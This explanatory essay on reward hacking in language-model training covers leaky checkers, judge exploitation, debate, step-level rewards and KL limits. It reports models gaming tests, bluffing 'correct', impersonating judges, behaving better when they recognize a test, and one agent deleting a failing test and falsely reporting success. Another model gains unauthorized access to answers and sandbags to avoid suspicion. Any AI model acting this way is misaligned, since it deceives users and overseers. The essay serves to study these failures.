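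Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that infinitely many numbers are the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways. One such number is 1,729, which equals both 1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³. The formal version asks for infinitely many positive whole-number solutions of

a³ + b³ = c³ + d³

but omits the requirement that the two pairs differ. Setting c = a and d = b solves the equation immediately, and the proof checker correctly accepts a trivial proof.

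The error is in the translation from ordinary language, and finding it takes judgment, because someone has to compare the formal statement with what the mathematician meant. If a policy writes both the statement and the proof, and is rewarded whenever the checker accepts, training will favor statements that are easier to prove than the intended one. A judge could review the statements, but training would then favor misstatements that the judge overlooks.

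A correct final answer reached by bad reasoning raises a similar issue. If two arithmetic mistakes cancel out, the answer matches the key, and the check correctly accepts it. This is a problem only if the developer also wanted a valid argument. Checking the argument requires a judge of the reasoning, such as DeepSeek's proof verifier, which can make mistakes of its own.

### When exact rewards teach bluffing

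A reward can teach a model to give false answers even if the checker never makes a mistake. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study models that have to say whether a program is correct or buggy. A model that answers "buggy" must supply an input on which the program fails, and the checker can confirm it by running the program. Tests cannot confirm the answer "correct" in the same way, so the model is always rewarded for it without proof, even when the program is buggy.

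Let *b* be the reward for saying "correct", *r* the reward for a valid counterexample, and *p* the chance that the model's counterexample is valid. On a buggy program, bluffing earns *b*, while trying to find the bug earns *pr* on average. The basic prediction is that honesty survives training when

pr / b > 1

If a model finds a valid counterexample 70% of the time and both rewards are 1, an honest attempt earns 0.7 on average and a bluff earns 1, so training teaches the model to bluff. If *r*, the reward for a valid counterexample, is raised to 2, an honest attempt earns 1.4 on average.

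Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven settings with small models. Besides programs, they used logic puzzles and arithmetic problems, where the safe answer was "I don't know". They defined honesty as collapsed when the model answered honestly in at most 20% of the relevant cases. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, while most runs with a ratio well below 1 did.

The simple comparison leaves out programs that really are correct. On these, training rightly rewards the answer "correct", and that also makes the model more likely to give the same answer for buggy programs. The fuller condition is

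pr / b > 1 + κ

where κ measures this extra pull. (It also replaces *p* with an average weighted toward programs on which the model still gives both answers.) As the model settles on the right answer for correct programs, κ shrinks. Runs just above the basic threshold can therefore become less honest before they recover. For two models that reviewed code, runs at a ratio of 1.25 fell almost to zero honesty and were still recovering when training ended.

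Rewarding counterexamples too heavily causes the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, the two code models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs after training, down from 80% and 74%. At a ratio of 2, they did about as well as before training.

A policy that improves quickly enough can also stop bluffing. In the logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate. Both gave the same average reward at first, but only the checker gave more reward for better attempts. At a ratio of 0.95, all the lottery runs collapsed. All four runs with the checker became less honest but then recovered to between 68% and 85%, because the model's success rate rose before it stopped trying.

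The collapsed models retained information about what was true. A simple detector fitted to the logic-puzzle model's internal activity before training could still separate the two kinds of puzzle afterwards, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.99. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, by contrast, the policy often lacked the information it needed to answer correctly.

These experiments exaggerate how often bluffing would be rewarded in practice. The researchers had hidden tests that could expose every buggy program, but left them out of the reward so that each buggy program would represent one whose bugs ordinary tests miss. A developer who ran a good test suite would reward far fewer bluffs.

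By the definition above, this reward is leaky because it gives credit for the answer "correct" on a buggy program. But the checker works properly, and adding tests can reduce the leak but not close it. The model also persuades no one, since it gives no argument for its bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov propose changing the rewards, which is neither an ordinary patch nor an improvement in judging. They would start with a generous reward for counterexamples and lower it once the model has become better at finding them.

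### A difference of degree

The same selection argument applies to all these cases. They differ in how easily a reader can notice the error and how well developers can confirm a fix, but neither difference depends only on whether the scorer is a test or a judge.

| What the scorer accepts | Scorer | Would a quick reading expose it? | Can developers confirm a repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that stores the test answers | Tests | Yes | Yes |
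| The sorting program, if no test repeats the largest number | Tests | Probably not | Only for errors they think to test |
| Text that makes no attempt to answer | Judge | Yes | Yes, for known types |
| A proof of a misstated theorem | Proof checker | Only if the reader compares the statements | Not without judgment |
| The sorting program with its explanation | Judge | Probably not | Not in general |

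One output can also involve both failures. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to update a set of tests but deleted one that kept failing, then told the user that it had converted the tests successfully. Deleting the test made the automatic check pass, and the report could mislead the user. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a Claude Mythos model exploited a leak by gaining unauthorized access to the correct answers. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

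A scorer with no false positives is fundamentally different from one with a few, because no amount of optimization can make the first accept a wrong output. But leaky tests and misled judges both have false positives, so this distinction doesn't show a difference in kind between them.

A repair to a test or judge is much more trustworthy when developers can confirm it without relying on the kind of judgment that failed. Helff and colleagues could do this by renaming the trains. Developers who improve a judge of essays or research proposals usually have to ask another judge whether the improvement worked, and that judge may make the same mistakes as the original. This problem is more common with judges because developers tend to use them where no exact check exists, but it also affects tests whose developers cannot fully specify what they want.

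### Models that track what the grader wants

A policy can exploit a test or mislead a judge without any concept of a grader. It may also learn to represent its grader and base its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model does this. A reward-seeking model can look well behaved as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

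To distinguish the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke it.

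| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 points. Both versions came from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the released model. In a wider set of 14 coding evaluations, the model also became more likely to follow the grader's supposed preferences on things like quotation marks, though the trend varied between tasks. When the documents gave users and developers conflicting preferences, with no grader involved, the model's choices changed comparatively little over training.

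Learning to exploit tests can strengthen this tendency. Højmark and colleagues applied the same method to gpt-oss-120b and to a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 points in the original and 86 in the cheating version.

Reward-seeking could lead to either failure. If a model believes that a few tests determine its reward, it may write a program that satisfies only those tests. If it believes that a reader's impression determines the reward, it may write whatever the reader is likely to believe. The experiments with promises and coding style suggest that training on leaky tests could affect how a model behaves when a judge grades it, but they don't show whether reward-seeking models write more convincing errors.

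### Test-gaming in late 2026

Estimates of how often models game tests vary widely. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, the average cheating rate over 25 scenarios was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs.

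Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than exploiting a leaky test. According to Faisal, it includes crossing boundaries and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

Rates also depend heavily on the task. Rogero's September report for MIRI cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of programming tasks. It also cites a review by the coding-tool company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to fix software problems. An auditing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Severe cases appear to be much rarer in ordinary use. Zhang studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found serious misreporting of success in around 2%.

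It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero compares three studies. Two found that they generally do, with GPT models as an exception in one and Claude models in the other. The third found that more capable models cheat less.

Low cheating rates in tests may partly reflect models recognizing that they are being tested. On a task designed to tempt models into cheating, peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but only 7% when a line was added saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. With the same line, the previous version, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a model's score on a recognizable test may understate how often it cheats elsewhere.

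## Whether better judging removes the problem

Some obvious ways to improve judges have not removed the problem. Judges that reason before grading, unanimous panels and stronger rubric judges still approved wrong outputs, and games that train a policy to write checkable solutions need an answer key. More promising remedies change the judge's procedure, give the judge a critic's objections to read, or limit how far training can go.

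### Committing to an answer first

The judge in Zhou's arithmetic experiment accepted most of the trained policy's wrong answers, although the same model could solve 93% of the problems on its own. Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem before scoring and to reject any answer it was unsure about, but it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer, compare it with the policy's, and accept only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2% on a sample of 128 problems, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer.

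In a stricter version, the judge solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer. On all 1,319 test problems, this version accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

A short argument explains why this works. Suppose the judge reaches its answer independently of the policy's. When the policy is wrong, the judge accepts only if it has produced the same wrong answer, so the judge must be wrong too. Therefore

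false-positive rate ≤ 1 − (judge's accuracy on the problems the policy got wrong)

A judge that solves 93% of these problems can have a false-positive rate of at most 7%. The actual rate is usually lower because the judge and the policy have to make the same mistake. If the judge is wrong on 7 problems out of 100 and gives the same answer as the policy on one of them, the false-positive rate is 1%.

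The bound can also show when a judge isn't working independently. An independent judge with a limit of 7% could not have accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, so the instruction to solve the problem first did not produce independent verdicts. Zhou attributes this to the judge seeing the policy's answer and being swayed by it, though the judge may also have skipped the instruction.

Zhou also used the stricter version as a training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and the policy's accuracy at arithmetic stayed roughly flat. Zhou did not train a policy against the version in which the judge sees the answer. In that version, the independence of the judge's own answer depends on how the judge behaves, and a policy might learn to write solutions that influence it.

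### Problems the judge cannot solve

The bound gives little protection when the judge is weak. If the judge solves only 20% of the problems, the false-positive rate could be as high as 80%. It reaches that level only if the policy consistently makes the same mistakes as the judge, but training could push the policy toward those mistakes because they are the only wrong answers that earn a reward.

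The judge also rejects every correct answer to a problem it cannot solve, because it accepts a correct answer only if it has found that answer itself. Training therefore doesn't reward the policy for solving problems the judge cannot. Oversight matters most on these problems, since nobody has an answer key for them and the policy may know more than whoever is checking.

Zhou found that the remedy became less effective in a programming experiment. A small Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge chose among them. The table shows the approval gap for the chosen programs when the judge had to commit to its own solution first and when it did not.

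| Judge | Ordinary judging | Committing first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 points | 63.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 points | 22.7 points |

Committing to its own solution first made the smallest judge worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. It helped the 8-billion-parameter judge, but a 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than the 8-billion one. Two correct programs can differ in every line, so checking whether the policy's program matches the judge's can't show whether it is right. The judge still has to assess the policy's program, which may be why a large gap remained.

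An essay or a research proposal has no single answer for the judge to commit to. Where the method works best, the judge in effect writes an answer key, and grading is an exact comparison against it. This supports the view that judges fail partly because they are assessing an answer they have been given, but the method avoids that kind of judging rather than improving it.

### Google DeepMind's debate experiment

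When a judge cannot solve a problem, another model may still show it where a solution goes wrong. Kenton and colleagues tested this by adding a critic to training. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The judge could solve about 66% of the mathematics problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

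In the baseline, the judge voted on the solution alone, and its votes set the reward. In debate, the same policy also played a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short critique before the judge voted. If six of the judge's eight votes favored the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both could reason privately, and the judge saw only their final text. After training, the developers would keep only the solver's first answer from the debate.

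| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward rose |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady for many steps |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy leveled off |

When trained against the judge alone, the policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The policy also used authoritative language and declared that problems were flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, and its verdicts corresponded less and less to whether the solutions were correct.

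Debate recovered about 45% of the difference between the two other peaks: (74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6). The gain in peak accuracy is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the fact that accuracy lasted. It may have lasted partly because training was slower. They cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs to keep them stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning would delay the point at which the solver finds exploits, but it would also delay its improvement in mathematics. It is less clear that slower learning would explain the higher peak.

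The critic also learned to mislead the judge. Without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, although critics still used capital letters and quibbled over wording. Such limits may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. The researchers think critics will mislead the judge unless developers restrict them.

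Instructions did little to counter these incentives. The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but late in training those critics rarely conceded anything. The same pressure was useful when the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, because training overrode the instruction and peak accuracy recovered to about its usual level.

A further experiment suggests that the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than at convincing the judge. The researchers used the answer key to train one critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, which it learned reasonably well. Another critic, rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict, improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy for the critic to learn from.

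Debate helped more when the judge was weaker. The researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. The baseline then failed sooner, while adding a critique and the solver's rebuttal almost restored the accuracy debate had reached with the normal judge. But some critics now invented quotations from the solutions they were attacking, and the judge was easily swayed.

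### Why exploits carry over to new problems

Kenton and colleagues also compared rewards on the training problems with rewards on held-out problems. The gap was much larger when the reward came from the answer key than when it came from the judge, and this contrast grew when they trained on only a fifth of the problems.

The policy earned similar rewards on training and held-out problems partly because it had learned to convince the judge. Developers usually take such a small difference as a reassuring sign that a model has learned something general. The researchers suggest that an exploit such as impersonating the judge works on almost any problem, while mathematical skills are more specific, though they say they do not yet understand the effect. If they are right, even a few exploitable training problems could affect behavior on many others, and measuring the judge's reward on new problems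 would not reveal this.

Kenton and colleagues found that a policy trained directly on a judge's verdicts learned to exploit the judge in every setup they tried. They therefore hypothesize that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something counteracts it. This hypothesis is the most direct challenge to the idea that better judges will solve the problem, but it is based on a limited set of tasks. In the earlier worked example, accuracy kept rising if the judge accepted correct answers more often than any kind of error the policy produced. The dispute is over whether longer training will eventually produce an error that the judge accepts more often than correct answers.

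### One persuasive adviser or two debaters

Before anyone had successfully used debate in training at this scale, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) compared it with advice from a single model. The judge had to answer a two-option question about a story it could not read. The single adviser could read the story and argued for an option the researchers had assigned, which was wrong half the time. In debate, two models that could read the story argued for opposite options. In both formats, the judge could see which quotations came from the story.

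| | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

The researchers then used best-of-*n* sampling to make the speakers more persuasive, with another model rating the arguments. With a single adviser, greater persuasiveness made the model judge less accurate, because it helped advisers arguing for the wrong option more than those arguing for the right one. In debates, it helped the side with the right answer more, and the judge became more accurate. So whether selecting for persuasion hurts accuracy can depend on whether the judge also hears an opposing argument.

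The benefit of debate may be smaller in ordinary judging. A judge who cannot read the story gains a lot just from seeing more of it, and two opposed speakers are likely to quote different passages. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) review earlier work and point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text. They add that the single-adviser baseline can be artificially weak when the adviser has to defend an answer it would not have chosen. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, describes the single adviser as a stand-in for RLHF, but a policy in RLHF normally chooses its own answer.

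Khan and colleagues selected arguments without training the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training debaters on the same kind of task also improved the judge's accuracy, although earlier attempts had shown no significant gain.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues gave the judge the problem and the full solution, so a critic could help only by finding errors. The critic was free to agree with the solution. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic tasks, comparing this setup with one in which the solver argued for its own answer unopposed.

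Debate helped in three pairs of critic and judge and had no effect in the other two. Where it helped, it cut the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often the judge rejected correct solutions. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one of the pairs where debate had no effect, the judge without a critic checked the solution itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31%, and otherwise mostly summarized what the critic had said.

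In the successful pairs, the judge ended up about as accurate as the critic, within 3 points on the study's main measure. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the judge adopting a better model's assessment. That helps if the critic is trustworthy, but if training can corrupt the critic, the same problem arises there. Elasky and colleagues did not train any models on these verdicts, and five pairs are too few to show that their conditions hold generally.

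To imitate training, the research group Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 questions and 50 critiques of each solution, then selected among them. On the programming questions, selecting solutions the judge rated highly lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, but selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference. On formal proofs, letting the solver reason at greater length worked better than adding debate. On abstract puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic.

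This seems to conflict with DeepMind's preliminary runs, in which critics that did not learn alongside the solver did no better than the baseline. The difference in methods may explain why. Selection works on one question at a time, so a policy cannot gradually learn tricks that defeat a fixed critic on every question. Training lets a policy learn such tricks, so an improving critic may matter more there. An improving critic can also learn to mislead the judge, though the solver can evidently still benefit. In a concurrent training experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, also on mathematics with a weaker judge, the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections.

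None of these experiments settles whether debate would help with tasks that have no definite answer. Debate could break a vague judgment into claims that are easier to check, but it could also give both sides more opportunities to sound convincing. The obfuscated arguments described earlier also show that a critic may be unable to find an error.

### Judging each step

A judge can also assess a solution one step at a time. If a ten-step solution ends in a wrong answer, a reward based on the answer makes all ten steps less likely, even if nine were sound. Scoring each step could single out the mistake, and could also catch bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. But rules can't usually check a step written in everyday language, so scoring steps usually requires a fallible judge, even when the final answer can be checked exactly.

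In 2022, Uesato and colleagues used mathematical word problems to compare feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Lightman and colleagues showed in 2023 that supervising steps can be highly effective for mathematical reasoning. The textbook also warns that a process reward model, which estimates whether each step is correct, may reward steps that merely look plausible.

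For the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on its reasoning model, DeepSeek rewarded correct final answers and a required format instead of using a learned reward model. It had found that learned reward models were vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training and took a lot of computation to retrain. With the answer and format rewards, an early version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition and learned long chains of reasoning without a judge checking its steps. The reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

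DeepSeek had also tried step-level rewards and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, gives three reasons: it was hard to define a step in general reasoning, it was hard to tell whether an intermediate step was correct, and using a model to judge steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking". "Inevitably" seems too strong as a general claim, because DeepSeek later succeeded in training against a proof verifier that it kept updating.

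Newer experiments show how badly a fixed step-level judge can fail. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on competition problems, using only step-level reward models for the reward. With a Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With a Qwen model, the reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step and then stop. A policy this small solves hardly any of these problems before training, so even an exact check would have had few correct answers to reward. The experiments are therefore better evidence that these judges can be exploited than that scoring steps prevents learning.

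When the researchers reworded the Skywork-trained policy's solutions without changing their mathematical content, the average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy's average was 0.246, so style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it didn't necessarily reflect sound reasoning. Before any training, rewording ordinary solutions had barely changed a larger Skywork model's scores, which again suggests that tests on fixed examples can miss what training will exploit.

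The way developers combine step scores creates further incentives. If the reward is the average score, a solution with two sound steps out of four scores 50%, and adding six trivial but true steps raises the score to 80%. If the reward is the lowest score, as with the Qwen model, adding a step cannot raise the reward and may lower it, so the safest solution contains very little. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports both padding and collapse to a single step, depending on the reward. In other runs, the policy failed the assigned problem, then appended a different problem that it had already solved, and received full credit.

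Similar tricks can work when a judge assesses an agent's actions. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives the example of a judge that looks for repeated attempts to fix a program, which an agent can satisfy by running the same test several times without fixing anything. The developers added automatic penalties for repeated and empty commands. They gave no reward for avoiding these commands, so that an agent could not gain points by gaming the new rule. They say this prevents most of the common tricks, but it covers only the patterns they listed.

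A safer arrangement is to count step scores only when the final result passes an exact check. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that does this for programs. A persuasive explanation then gets no reward if the program fails. But this protection requires a good exact check, so it doesn't help with tasks that depend entirely on judgment.

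### Stopping early and limiting drift

If accuracy rises before it falls, developers could stop training at the peak, but the judge's scores don't show where the peak is. In both the earlier worked example and DeepMind's baseline, the scores kept rising after accuracy peaked.

DeepSeek still used a form of early stopping. In the final stage of training *DeepSeek-R1*, it used rewards based on human-like preferences for general tasks only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. That limit may be sensible for this model and these rewards, but other developers cannot assume it applies to theirs. To find their own limit, they need some measure of quality other than the reward model's score.

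Another common safeguard penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. Training then maximizes

average reward − c × KL divergence

where a larger *c* holds the policy closer to the starting model. DeepSeek-R1 used a value of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. A penalty with a moving reference limits how quickly a policy changes, but the policy can still end up far from where it began.

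The penalty measures how far the policy has moved, and takes no account of whether its answers have become more correct. For a policy with a few types of answer, the formula has a known solution, in which each type's new share is proportional to

old share × exp(acceptance rate ÷ c)

The table compares two judges on the starting policy from the earlier worked example, which produces 10% correct answers, 30% convincing errors and 60% plain errors. Both judges accept 95% of the correct answers and 10% of the plain errors, and differ only in how often they accept convincing errors.

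| Penalty *c* | Accuracy if the judge accepts 98% of convincing errors | Accuracy if it accepts 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 2% | nearly 100% |

The loosest of these settings is by far the best with the less gullible judge but disastrous with the more gullible one, for which 0.2 is best. Approval at the loosest setting would be 98% with the more gullible judge and 95% with the other, so the worse outcome would look slightly better. To choose *c* well, a developer needs to know how often the judge accepts convincing errors *after* training has found them, which requires knowing which answers are wrong.

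Developers can tune these limits on similar tasks with known answers, but the judge may fail at a different point on the tasks they care about. They can also ask experts to label a small sample. With 400 labeled answers, an accuracy of about 73% has a standard error of roughly 2 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large drop in accuracy, but not to reliably detect a difference as small as the one between DeepMind's baseline and debate peaks. If the experts can't recognize the convincing errors either, a larger sample won't reveal them.
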